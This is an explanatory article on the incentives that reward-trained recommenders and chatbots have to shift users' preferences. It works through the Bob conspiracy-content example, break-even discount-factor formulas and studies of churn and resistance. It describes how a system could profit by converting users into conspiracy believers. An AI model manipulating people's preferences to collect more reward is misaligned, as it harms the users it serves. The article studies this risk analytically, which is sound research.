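# Discounting and the investment logic of shaping a person's preferences

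## What does it mean to invest in a person's preferences?

Many AI systems interact with the same person repeatedly. A recommender system, which picks the posts or videos in a feed, does so each time the person opens the app, and a chatbot does so with every reply. Developers often train such systems on the person's reactions, such as clicks, viewing time or ratings. A system trained this way can get good reactions by serving the preferences the person already has. It can also change those preferences into ones that are easier to serve, even if doing so brings some bad reactions for a while. Changing them is like an investment, with an early loss and a later gain. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of both and on how much the later gain counts. Firms face a similar decision when they advertise, or when they sell cheaply at first to win customers who will find it hard to leave, so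 economists studied it long before computer scientists did.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the AI version to a wide audience in 2019, in his book *Human Compatible* and in public talks. He argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes one of those talks, in which Russell said of such an algorithm, "The state of the world in this case is your brain." Russell repeats the point in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and adds that the effect may be feeding polarisation.

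It is widely accepted that preferences change, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects the evidence from psychology and economics. For example, people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand. They also view a medical treatment more favorably when a doctor quotes its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. The further claim that software can shift a preference in a useful direction, and that doing so is worthwhile, needs a quantitative model.

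### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, supply a case small enough to work through by hand. A system deals with a man called Bob, step after step. At each step it can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is (or returns him to that condition if he has been converted). Bob's ratings depend on which Bob is rating:

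| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | −100 | +10 |
| Bob once converted | +100 | −100 |

The usual model for repeated decisions of this sort is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward, which is a number that scores each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward.

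A designer can total a system's rewards over time by fixing a horizon, H, which is the number of steps included in the sum. Another option is a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 90 if it arrives in one step and 81 if it arrives in two. Researchers call a system with H = 1 or γ = 0 myopic because it counts only the current step's reward. Carroll and colleagues use horizons, which play a similar role to discount factors.

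In the ordinary version of the model, the reward function never changes, so the same action in the same state always earns the same score. This cannot describe Bob, so the 2024 paper introduces the dynamic reward Markov decision process, which adds the person's preference state, written θ. This state includes whatever determines how the person rates the system's actions at that moment, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes. Each θ has its own reward function. The rule for what happens next now governs θ too, so the action at one step can determine which reward function applies at the next. In Bob's case, the outside world has only one state, and only his preference state changes.

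Bob as he is now would want the system never to show him the content, even if he later became a believer. Once converted, he would want the system always to show it, even if he later lapsed, so no policy is best by both sets of ratings.

### Influence compared with what?

Bob might have drifted into conspiracy theories on his own, so a claim that the system influenced him needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the policy of always doing nothing. Bob's natural evolution is the course his preference states would follow under that policy (strictly, a probability distribution over possible courses). A policy influences Bob if it produces a different course, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under that objective influences him.

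The term "shaping" doesn't imply that the influence is good or bad. The same paper has a parallel to the Bob example in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to go and work out. Tired Diana rates the nudge −100 and being left alone +10, while energised Diana rates the nudge +100 and being left alone −100. The numbers and rules are the same as in Bob's case, yet many readers will feel that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone, so the difference must come from something outside the mathematics.

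It is clear what doing nothing means in Bob's case, but less clear for a news feed, which has to show something. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used a recommender that picks at random as a stand-in for having none. In a news example, the 2024 paper treats showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. This is a weakness of the definition, because the same behaviour can count as influence under one baseline and not under another, though it doesn't affect Bob's case.

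The definition is also broad enough to include side effects. A system rewarded purely for acting at random would count as influencing people if its random actions happened to change them. Manipulation is a narrower idea. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Shaping can happen without intent, covertness or harm. A system with an incentive to shape people may also not act on it, since it may have had too little training or too little data to learn the strategy.

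### Cost, gain and persistence

Suppose the system meets Bob as he is. If it leaves him alone, it earns 10 at every step. If it shows him the content at every step, it earns −100 at the first step and 100 at every step after that. Showing the content therefore earns 110 less than leaving him alone at the first step and 90 more at every later step.

The cost of influence, c, is the reward the system gives up now, compared with its best alternative, to change a preference. For Bob, c = 110, which is 100 of displeasure plus the 10 the system would have earned by doing nothing. The gain, g, is the extra reward per step once the preference has changed, here 100 − 10 = 90. The 10 is what the system would earn per step by leaving Bob alone. The gain is not the full 200-point rise in Bob's rating of the content, because the system had no reason to keep showing him the content before his preference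 changed.

Persistence, ρ, is the share of the gain that survives from one step to the next, from 0 (gone at once) to 1 (permanent). If ρ were 0.5, Bob's gains would be 90, 45, 22.5 and so on. In the example they do not shrink, so ρ = 1, but only as long as the content keeps coming. After one step without it, Bob returns to his natural state. Keeping Bob converted requires no sacrifice here because the content that does so is also the content he now enjoys, but this need not hold elsewhere.

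The converted Bob rates doing nothing at −100, so stopping would give the system 200 less in that step than carrying on, and afterwards it would go back to getting 10. A myopic system would never convert Bob, but if it found him already converted, it would keep feeding him.

Whether c is large or small depends on how easily the system can move people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make the general point that a system able to influence people cheaply will often have an incentive to do so, while one whose outputs barely affect anybody probably will not. As for g, some preferences bring in more reward than others for fairly mundane reasons. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues mention two: there may simply be more content to suit a given taste, and a person with a strong taste engages more than a lukewarm one. Their model shows the effect of strength directly. It describes an item by one list of numbers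 and the user's preferences by another, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the value of the item to the user. Double every number in the user's list and the same item is worth twice as much. (A person who is easier to predict may also be worth more, which is the motive Russell had in mind.)

### Who does the rating

The investment in Bob exists because the converted Bob rates the later steps. Carroll and colleagues call the objective that works this way real-time reward. It is the sum, over all steps, of the reward at each step as rated by the preferences the person has at that step:

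R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

where θ₀ is the person's preference state at the start, θ₁ the state one step later, and so on. With discounting, each term also gets its power of γ.

If we instead rate every step by Bob's initial preferences, showing him the content scores −100 each time, and leaving him alone scores 10. Showing the content now loses 110 a step instead of gaining 90, so it never makes up the initial loss, however little we discount the future. Objectives that fix the rater in advance have other problems, but they remove this return on changing a person's preferences.

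Carey and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different method. They draw a decision as a diagram of causes and effects and ask whether a path leads from the system's choice, through some variable, to its reward. A system that maximises clicks can have an incentive to control the user's opinions only if the content it shows affects those opinions and the changed opinions then affect the clicks it is rewarded for. The diagram can show that such a path exists, but whether using it is worthwhile depends on c, g, ρ and γ.

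Designers rarely set out to adopt the real-time reward objective, but they get something close to it when they maximise clicks or ratings over time, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting a system by trial and error so that it collects more reward) to maximise total engagement is therefore maximising a sum in which the user rates each step by their preferences at that step, which may have changed along the way. It needs no explicit model of those preferences, because the history of past clicks carries much of the relevant information and training can exploit regularities in how people change. A chatbot would be in the same position if its developers collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every reply and trained it to maximise the total over a whole conversation. As of 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not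 know this to be common practice.

The match is only approximate. People click on things they later regret, so a click is a poor record even of a current preference. The comparison also assumes that the system can infer a person's state from the data, that different people change in the same way, and that training covers the range of people the system will later serve.

A deeper objection is that Bob's numbers may be rigged. If Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, surely he would rate the first exposure far below −100, and lower still the longer the system was going to influence him. The researchers reply in the 2024 paper that the converted Bob could raise his own ratings to match, and the two would keep escalating forever. They defend the values more modestly, as the sort of answers one might get by asking each Bob to score each option.

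That reply does not settle whether one Bob's points are worth the same as the other's, and using real-time reward requires assuming that they are. Another example from the paper shows how much this assumption matters. A person in an ordinary state rates doing nothing 5 and influence 0. After influence, the same person rates doing nothing 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer doing nothing to influence by 5 points. Real-time reward still favours influence at every step but the last, because c is 5 and g is 20 − 5 = 15. The whole gain comes from the person giving higher ratings after influence.

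### Two things that look similar

A music service that plays Bob a jazz record to find out whether he likes jazz also gives something up now for a return later. The service gains information about Bob, but this doesn't change how he would rate jazz. Shaping his preferences requires that rating to differ from what it would otherwise have been. A single act may do both, since hearing the record might also give Bob a taste for jazz.

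It is not always clear whether a change in what someone wants is a change in their preferences. A person who has just eaten breakfast does not want another one, and a person who has learned a new fact may want something different from before. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either is a change in reward, but they leave the question open because current methods for inferring preferences from behaviour cannot cleanly separate tastes from beliefs, moods and appetite. The distinction matters less for the investment calculation than it might seem, because a full stomach can be treated as a preference state with very low persistence.

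Persuasion that is rewarded within the same step can also look like investment. Suppose developers train a chatbot on ratings of single replies. A flattering reply affects the reader before the reader scores it, so the system gives up nothing and has no later return to wait for. Clickbait is similar, because the click comes immediately. Either may change the person's preference state, in which case it is influence by the definition above, and a myopic system can have a strong incentive to produce it. Bob's case is an investment because his preferences have not yet changed when he rates the first piece of conspiracy content.

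## How patient must a system be before changing a preference pays?

Carroll and colleagues add up Bob's ratings without discounting. Converting him lowers the total by 110 points in the first step and raises it by 90 in each later step, so the system is 20 points behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three. With a horizon of three steps or more, it does best to convert him.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard mathematical reason for using a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon. When a task has no fixed end, a γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite and guarantees that some common algorithms settle on an answer. A developer could choose γ for these reasons without thinking about influence, but the choice also determines whether the system gains by converting Bob.

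### The break-even rule

Suppose the system changes a preference now, at cost c, and the gains of g, ρg, ρ²g and so on begin one step later. After discounting, and compared with leaving the preference alone, shaping is worth

−c + γg + γ²ρg + γ³ρ²g + …

Each gain in this sum equals the previous one multiplied by γρ, which makes it a geometric series. As long as γρ is below 1, such a series adds up to its first term divided by 1 − γρ, so the net value is

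−c + γg / (1 − γρ)

Shaping pays when this is above zero, which means when γg > c(1 − γρ). Collecting the terms that contain γ gives γ(g + ρc) > c. The break-even discount factor is therefore

γ* = c / (g + ρc)

For Bob, with ρ = 1, γ* is 110 / (90 + 110) = 0.55. At γ = 0.5 the later gains are worth 45 + 22.5 + 11.25 + … = 90, which is 20 less than the cost. At γ = 0.6 they are worth 135, which is 25 more than the cost.

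### When no amount of patience is enough

If the gain from converting Bob wears off, the system needs to be more patient. With the cost still at 110 and the first gain still at 90, the threshold rises as persistence falls:

| Persistence (ρ) | All later gains, undiscounted | Break-even discount factor (γ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 112.5 | 0.98 |
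| 0.1 | 100 | none |

In the last row the formula gives 1.09, but a discount factor can't exceed 1. As the middle column shows, even a system that weighted the distant future as much as the present could collect only 90 + 9 + 0.9 and so on, a total of 100, which is less than the 110 the conversion costs.

In general, the gains add up to g/(1 − ρ) without discounting, and discounting can only reduce that total. Shaping therefore loses at every discount factor below 1 if c is at least g/(1 − ρ). This limit on c is twice the first gain when ρ is 0.5, ten times when ρ is 0.9, and a hundred times when ρ is 0.99. A permanent change has no such limit, so however large c is and however small the gain per step, shaping is worthwhile at some discount factor below 1. For Bob, if ρ is below 0.18, even the most patient system would lose by shaping his preference.

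At the other extreme, ρ = 0, the whole return comes at the next step and γ* is c/g. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a test environment with this structure in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. At each step an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point immediately and raises it by one point at the next step, with no effect after that. The formula gives a threshold of 0.5.

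The researchers trained their agents at γ = 0, so the agents should never have cooperated, and under ordinary training they almost never did. But the agents often learned to cooperate when an outer training process repeatedly replaced the worst performers in a large population with copies of the best. So the γ in the developer's settings may understate how much weight the whole training process gives to later reward, and the break-even rule applies to the whole process.

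### What moves the threshold most

Only the ratio of c to g matters, together with ρ. If Bob doubled all his ratings, both c and g would double and the threshold would stay at 0.55. Thresholds for a range of cases are as follows:

| Cost as a multiple of the first gain (c/g) | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | none |
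| 20 | 0.95 | none | none |

When the cost of influence, c, is small relative to the gain, g, how long the change lasts hardly affects the threshold, because the first gain alone exceeds the cost. If c is a tenth of g, a change that lasts and one that halves in strength at every step have almost the same threshold. But doubling the cost nearly doubles the threshold.

When changing a preference requires a large initial loss, the system needs many steps of gains to recover it, so the change must persist long enough for those gains to arrive. If the loss is five times the first gain, a permanent change is worthwhile for any system with γ above 0.83, while one that halves at every step is never worthwhile. A small increase in persistence, ρ, lowers the threshold γ* by about the square of γ* times that increase. Raising ρ by 0.01 therefore lowers a γ* of 0.1 by only 0.0001, but it lowers a γ*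 of 0.95 by about 0.009, which is a lot when the threshold is only 0.05 away from 1.

The formula can also be solved for the cost at which shaping stops being worthwhile for a given γ, which is γg/(1 − γρ). If γ is 0.99 and Bob's conversion is permanent, that cost is 8,910, so Bob would have to rate the first piece of conspiracy content at −8,900 instead of −100 for converting him to stop being worthwhile. If ρ were 0.9, a rating of about −810 would be enough, and if ρ were 0.5, about −170. A person's initial dislike is therefore weak protection against a very patient system unless the effect of the influence also fades.

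### How long is a step?

A discount factor means little until we know how long a step lasts, and step length varies greatly between systems. In *RecoMind* (2025), a training framework for recommenders, one step is one item shown to the user, and the calculation covers a single session, which ends when the user leaves. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on conversational agents, a step is one message from the agent. Other systems might take one step a day.

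The discount factor for a long step is the factor for a short step raised to the power of the number of short steps in the long one. Even a discount factor of 0.99 per message falls to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, over 50 messages. If each step in Bob's story were 50 messages long, the system would still convert him, since 0.61 is above the threshold of 0.55. If each step were 60 messages long, the factor would be about 0.547, and converting him would not quite be worthwhile. A threshold of 0.55 per 50 messages is equivalent to about 0.988 per message.

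Persistence must be converted in the same way. A taste that keeps 99% of its strength from one message to the next keeps only 61% after 50 messages. Combining a γ per message with a ρ per week would give a meaningless threshold. The cost and the gain must also be totals over the same step as the discount factor.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, used the same power rule to adjust γ when the interval between actions changes, for agents that act many times per second. If γ stays fixed while the steps get shorter, the agent becomes more short-sighted in real time. At γ = 0.99, an agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead, which is ten seconds if it acts ten times a second but only two seconds if it acts fifty times a second.

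A developer training a language model can apply the discount factor per token (a word or piece of a word) or per complete reply. At 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives 300 tokens later has a weight of only about 0.05. At 0.99 per reply, a reward that arrives one reply later keeps almost all its value. If each of Bob's steps were one 300-token reply, a system trained with the per-token discount would leave him alone, while one trained with the per-reply discount would convert him.

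Both ways of counting, by turn and by token, are in use for agents that work in several turns. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the discount once per turn, while *VAGEN* (2025), a method for agents that handle images as well as text, has a separate discount factor for tokens. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove that the two ways give the same total reward when γ = 1, if the rewards and stopping rules are the same. With any lower γ, the choice of unit also affects how patient the system is.

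### From discount factors to horizons

A number of steps is easier to think about than a discount factor, so researchers often convert γ into a rough horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² and so on. The horizon is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

For a permanent change (ρ = 1), the break-even discount factor γ* is c/(c + g), which converts to a rough horizon of 1 + c/g steps. The system incurs the cost in one step and needs c/g more to recover it, which is the payback period a business would calculate for a new machine. For Bob, the horizon is 1 + 110/90, or about 2.2 steps, which fits the undiscounted result that converting him is worthwhile from the third step. If the cost were 20 times the gain, the system would need a horizon of about 21 steps.

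At γ = 0.99, the rough horizon is 100 steps, but rewards beyond it still carry over a third of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead measures the horizon as the number of steps that hold half the weight, which is 69 here. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen small share of the weight. If that share is 5%, the horizon is about 300 steps. So a system with a rough horizon of 100 steps can still gain from changing a preference when the benefits take longer than that to make up for the initial loss, provided they are large enough.

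Developers have good reasons to choose a γ well above Bob's 0.55. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, tested values from 0.5 to 1 on an agent that collected rewards on a grid. The best value was 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) when the rewards were close together and 0.969 (about 32 steps) when they were spread out. These tasks didn't involve influencing anyone, and a step on a grid isn't comparable to a message or a session. But they show how ordinary tuning can raise γ when rewards are far away, and a developer who tuned a recommender this way could cross the threshold for shaping without intending to.

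### If the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the system can predict the effects of its influence, that there is only one change to make, that the gain follows a steady pattern, and that the person doesn't react. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly.

Uncertainty about the effect usually raises the threshold. If showing Bob the content had only a 50% chance of converting him, and the system would go back to leaving him alone after a failure, the expected gain would halve and γ* would rise from 0.55 to 0.71. A failed attempt still provides information about similar users, which partly offsets the lower expected gain. If the system overestimates g, it will shape people at a loss.

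Allowing for more than one change can lower the threshold. Suppose the first change costs 50 and brings in nothing, but makes possible a second, also costing 50, that earns 90 more per step from then on. The first change would never be worth making alone, but the two together are worth making at any γ above 0.60. When influence takes many steps, its cost also depends on how quickly people change and how long the effect lasts.

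Preference changes from other sources mostly work in the opposite direction. If Bob had a 10% chance at each step of becoming a conspiracy theorist on his own, the advantage of converting him early would shrink by about a tenth per step, much as if ρ were 0.9.

A gain that grows over time also lowers the threshold. If Bob became keener the more he saw, so that the gain rose by 5% per step, γ* would fall slightly, to 0.54. If a gain later turns into a loss, there may no longer be a single threshold. Samiei and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take 10 points now or choose a path that gives 0, then 50, then −50. The path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent discounts the 50 too heavily to wait for it, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain. If the 10 stands for what a system gives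 up to influence someone, the system would do so only if it were moderately patient. These limits would also change if the system did not discount by a constant γ.

The assumption that Bob does not react may matter most, since people can leave. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats the discount factor as the probability of surviving to the next step, and the same interpretation suits a service that may lose its users. If a user has a 10% chance of leaving at every step whatever the system does, a system with γ = 0.6 behaves as if γ were 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and converting Bob is no longer worthwhile.

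Influence may also drive people away. Suppose Bob might quit right after the first piece of conspiracy content. The system would then lose the 10 points per step it could have earned by leaving his preferences alone. If the chance of quitting is 50%, γ* rises to 0.73. If it is 90%, no discount factor makes influencing him worthwhile.

A person can also stay but respond less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user whose opinions shift with what they click on. The platform did best when the user kept clicking at a fixed rate and worst when the user reduced their clicking to zero. In the break-even formula, fewer clicks reduce g, or ρ if the user withdraws gradually, and either change raises the threshold.

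The risk of losing people does not always deter a system, though. In *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), users stay only while they like what they get. One example has two equally common types of user. Both types like the first category of content about 80% of the time. One type likes the second category 95% of the time, and the other type likes it 10% of the time.

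The safer category does better in any single round, but always recommending the divisive one gets an average of 9.55 likes per user, against about 4 for the safe one, because the users who enjoy it stay so long. Preferences are fixed in this model, but the same arithmetic applies to shaping them. A system could rationally accept losing many of the people it tries to change if those who remain are valuable enough.

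## What does changing a preference cost, and how long does the change last?

The system needs only one step to convert Bob, and the content that converted him also keeps him converted. Most people would take longer to change, many would drift back unless the system kept working on them, and some would stop using the system.

### What the system gives up

Bob's cost of influence is mostly the displeasure it causes, but a system can also lose reward without displeasing anyone. If a music service plays an acceptable song instead of a listener's favourite, it loses reward equal to the difference between the listener's ratings of the two songs.

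Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024), in *Influencing Bandits*, studied a recommender that deliberately gives up reward of this kind. It has two items to show, and each user prefers one or the other. Its goal is for as many people as possible to prefer item 1 at the end. When a user likes an item, the population shifts slightly towards that item, and when a user dislikes it, the population shifts towards the other one, so a user's dislike of item 2 helps the system reach its goal.

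The researchers proved that the best policy shows item 1 to its fans only if they are more likely to like item 1 than to dislike item 2. In one of their examples, fans of item 1 like it 70% of the time and like item 2 only 10% of the time. Showing them item 1 moves the population in the desired direction 70% of the time, but showing them item 2 does so 90% of the time, so the system keeps showing them item 2 even though they nearly always dislike it. Fans of item 2 also get item 2, which they like half the time.

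This policy ends with 83% of people preferring item 1, while the same formula gives 62.5% for a system that always shows people their favourite. But in the long run the shaping policy gets about 0.17 likes per visit, against about 0.63 for showing favourites. This loss continues for as long as the system maintains the higher share, because the population would drift back to 62.5% if the system went back to showing favourites. If the system's objective also counted likes, a fan of item 1 would have to be worth at least 2.2 more likes per visit than a fan of item 2 to justify the shaping policy. The objective of the paper's recommender doesn't include the lost likes, because it counts only people's final preferences.

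Upkeep is a cost that continues for as long as the change lasts. If keeping Bob converted took 40 points per step, the system's gain from converting him would fall from 90 to 50 points per step, and the break-even discount factor, γ*, would rise from 0.55 to 0.69. If upkeep were 90 points or more per step, converting him would never be worthwhile.

A system can also choose between paying for upkeep and letting the change fade. With upkeep of u per step, the later gains are worth γ(g − u)/(1 − γ). Without it, they are worth γg/(1 − γρ), as in the one-step formula. Upkeep is the better choice when

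u < gγ(1 − ρ)/(1 − γρ)

Suppose Bob's new taste would halve at every step without upkeep. To maintain it, a system with γ = 0.5 would give up as many as 30 points per step, and a system with γ = 0.9 would give up as many as about 74. So how long the taste lasts depends partly on the system, since a more patient one will give up more to keep it from fading.

### When influence takes many steps

Suppose that Bob holds out for a while, so the system must pay c at each of n steps before a permanent gain of g per step begins. Compared with leaving him alone, this is worth

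−c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + gγⁿ(1 + γ + γ² + …)

Both brackets are geometric sums, and adding them up gives

[−c(1 − γⁿ) + gγⁿ] / (1 − γ)

This is above zero when γⁿ(c + g) > c, so the break-even discount factor is

γ* = (c/(c + g))^(1/n)

With Bob's numbers, γ* is 0.55 for one step, about 0.89 for five steps and about 0.97 for twenty. These values correspond to rough horizons, 1/(1 − γ), of about 2, 9 and 34 steps. By the same formula, a system with γ = 0.9 could accept Bob's bad ratings for up to five steps, and one with γ = 0.99 for up to 59.

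Fading also matters more when influence is slow. If Bob's gain shrank by a tenth per step after he changed, five steps of influence would be worthwhile only if γ were at least about 0.95. Ten steps would not be worthwhile at any γ, because they would lose 1,100 points and the later gains would total only 900.

### The risk that the person leaves

Since a constant chance h of leaving at each step turns γ into γ(1 − h), shaping pays only if γ(1 − h) is above γ*. The highest leaving rate the investment can survive is therefore 1 − γ*/γ. For a system with γ = 0.99, the limits are:

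| Steps of influence needed | Break-even discount factor (γ*) | Highest leaving rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 2% |

Even a very patient system would therefore gain nothing from a twenty-step campaign if 3% of its users left at each step for unrelated reasons.

A model with no discount factor can still discount future rewards if users may leave. In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) assume that a user leaves for good after the first recommendation they dislike. The value of a recommendation is then p(1 + V), where p is the probability that the user likes it and V is the value of everything that follows. Here p acts as the discount factor γ, but it depends on what the system recommends.

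The leaving rate in such a model changes over time. In the example described earlier, half the users love a divisive category and the other half mostly dislike it. If the system always recommends that category, 47.5% of users leave in the first round, about 13% of the remainder leave in the second, and about 6% in the third. The rate then settles near 5%, because nearly everyone remaining is a fan. Approval among remaining users rises from about 53% to 94% in three rounds. A developer who saw only that rise might conclude that the system had changed people's tastes, but tastes in this model are fixed and only the mix of users changes.

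The leaving rate can also depend on the person's preferences, which can make changing them more worthwhile for the system. A system with γ = 0.6 and a 10% leaving rate earns slightly more by not converting Bob. If converting him lowered his chance of leaving to 5%, the system would convert him, because doing so would be worth about 26 points in total, against about 22 for not converting him.

A recommender loses more by making unpopular recommendations when it has a competitor. Nadkarni and colleagues ran some preliminary simulations with two recommenders that push the population in opposite directions. Users are more likely to go to the recommender that has pleased people like them before, so a recommender that shows people things they dislike loses visitors and the chance to influence them. In some cases one recommender ended up with most of the users of both types, and in others each type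 settled on a different recommender.

### People who drift back, and people who resist

In many models of opinion, people have an innate view that they return to. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) represent an opinion as a number between −1 and 1. When a user clicks on a recommendation, their next opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion (weight α), the current opinions of the people around them (weight β) and the recommendation (the remaining weight). When they don't click, the recommendation is left out and the other two weights increase so that they sum to 1.

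In the simplest case, a person has no social contacts, so the weight β falls on their own current opinion. Once they stop clicking, the distance between their opinion and their innate opinion shrinks to β/(α + β) of its previous size at each step. If the system's reward is proportional to that distance, ρ equals this fraction. The researchers assume that α is at least as large as β, so ρ can't exceed 0.5. The weights in two of their simulations imply values of 0.4 and 0.2. At ρ = 0.2, Bob's γ* is 0.98, so converting him would almost never be worthwhile for a system that had to stop showing him the content afterwards.

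Other people can slow this return. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2, and a platform keeps recommending the same thing to a population that shares one innate opinion. People who always click end up 62.5% of the way from that opinion to the recommendation. A person who stops clicking while everyone else carries on settles 25% of the way there, because their friends have moved. Changing many people together therefore leaves a permanent shift that changing one person would not.

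Mollabagher and Naghizadeh focus mainly on people who notice the drift and resist it. Whenever such a user's opinion has moved too far from their innate one, the user reduces their probability of clicking by a fixed proportion. They prove that if constant clicking would push the opinion past the user's limit, the probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. Their earlier paper, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, instead models a single user who clicks for a set part of each period and shortens that part only until the drift is tolerable, so the platform can keep some of their attention.

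In the break-even calculation, this resistance makes influence less worthwhile. In one of the simulations, each reduction cuts clicking by a sixth. Suppose that Bob, once converted, used the service a sixth less after every step, so that his ratings brought in 100, 83, 69 and so on, while an unconverted Bob would give 10 at every step forever. Converting him would then be worthwhile only if γ were between about 0.62 and 0.976. Above that range, hundreds of later steps carry enough weight that the steady 10 is worth more, because the converted Bob's ratings can never add up to more than 600.

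A learning system might not detect this cost, however. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also simulated a platform with one user who resisted and 99 who always clicked, where the platform chose recommendations by the users' average click rate. The platform's payoff barely changed when the resisting user withdrew. Resistance deters such a platform only if many people resist or if the platform tracks each person separately.

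### People who remember their choices

In other models, people have no innate opinion to return to. Agarwal and Brown's *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2024) describes a person whose tastes depend on their past picks. In each round, the recommender shows a menu of several items and the person picks one. An item's chance of being picked depends on its score, and the scores depend on the person's memory, which is the share of past picks that went to each item. Older picks count for less, because each round multiplies their weight by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, the memory covers roughly the last ten picks, and with 0.99, roughly the last hundred. In Agarwal and Brown's 2022 version, the factor was 1, so every past pick counted equally.

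The same factor determines how quickly the person changes and how quickly the change fades, so a taste that is quick to instil also fades quickly. For a new item to make up half of someone's memory, they must pick it about 7 times in a row if the factor is 0.9 and about 69 times if it is 0.99. If they then stopped picking it, its share would halve after about the same number of rounds.

Suppose Bob's gain began only when half of his memory was conspiracy content, and he then kept choosing the content, which would keep the memory fresh at no cost. The formula for n steps would then give a γ* of about 0.92 with the shorter memory and 0.991 with the longer one. Both figures are optimistic because they assume Bob picks the new item every time. With a menu of five equally attractive items, he would pick it on average only once in five rounds.

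If every past pick counts equally, a person becomes harder to change as their history grows. Someone with 10 past picks needs 10 more to bring a new item up to half of their record, and someone with 1,000 needs 1,000 more. Influencing someone early takes fewer picks, and the effect also fades slowly because each later pick changes the record only slightly.

Agarwal and Brown's results also suggest that forgetting helps the recommender in the long run. They assume that an item's appeal grows roughly in proportion to its share of the person's memory. If memory fades, their algorithm can steer the person to nearly any mix of items and, over many rounds, earn almost as much per round as the best of those mixes would. If memory never fades, they prove this only for mixes that the recommender could produce at any moment, whatever the person remembered. The recommender can move a forgetful person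 further from their starting preferences, but it has to keep steering them.

*Influencing Bandits* has a similar contrast. In one version of the model, the population's preferences reflect a growing stock of past reactions, so each new reaction changes them less than the last, just as each new review changes a restaurant's average rating less. In the other version, the stock stays the same size and each reaction has the same effect. The best policy and the final share of people who prefer item 1 are the same in both versions, but the speed differs. If the stock starts at 100 reactions, closing 90% of the gap in the example above takes about 380 visits when influence is constant and about 4,500 when it weakens. When influence weakens, a system that discounts the future has a reason to influence the population early or not at all.

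### What experiments with chatbots have measured

Since 2024, researchers have measured how long changes last after a conversation with an AI system. An early study found that they could last almost undiminished. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, the reverse of Bob's conversion. In their first study, 1,055 people answered the opening questions, and the 72% who believed in a conspiracy theory continued to the experiment. Of these, 60% discussed their theory with the model and the rest discussed a neutral topic. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

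Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more among participants who discussed their theory than in the control group. The researchers surveyed participants after ten days and two months and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not come back, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, so the same effort produces less change in some people than in others.

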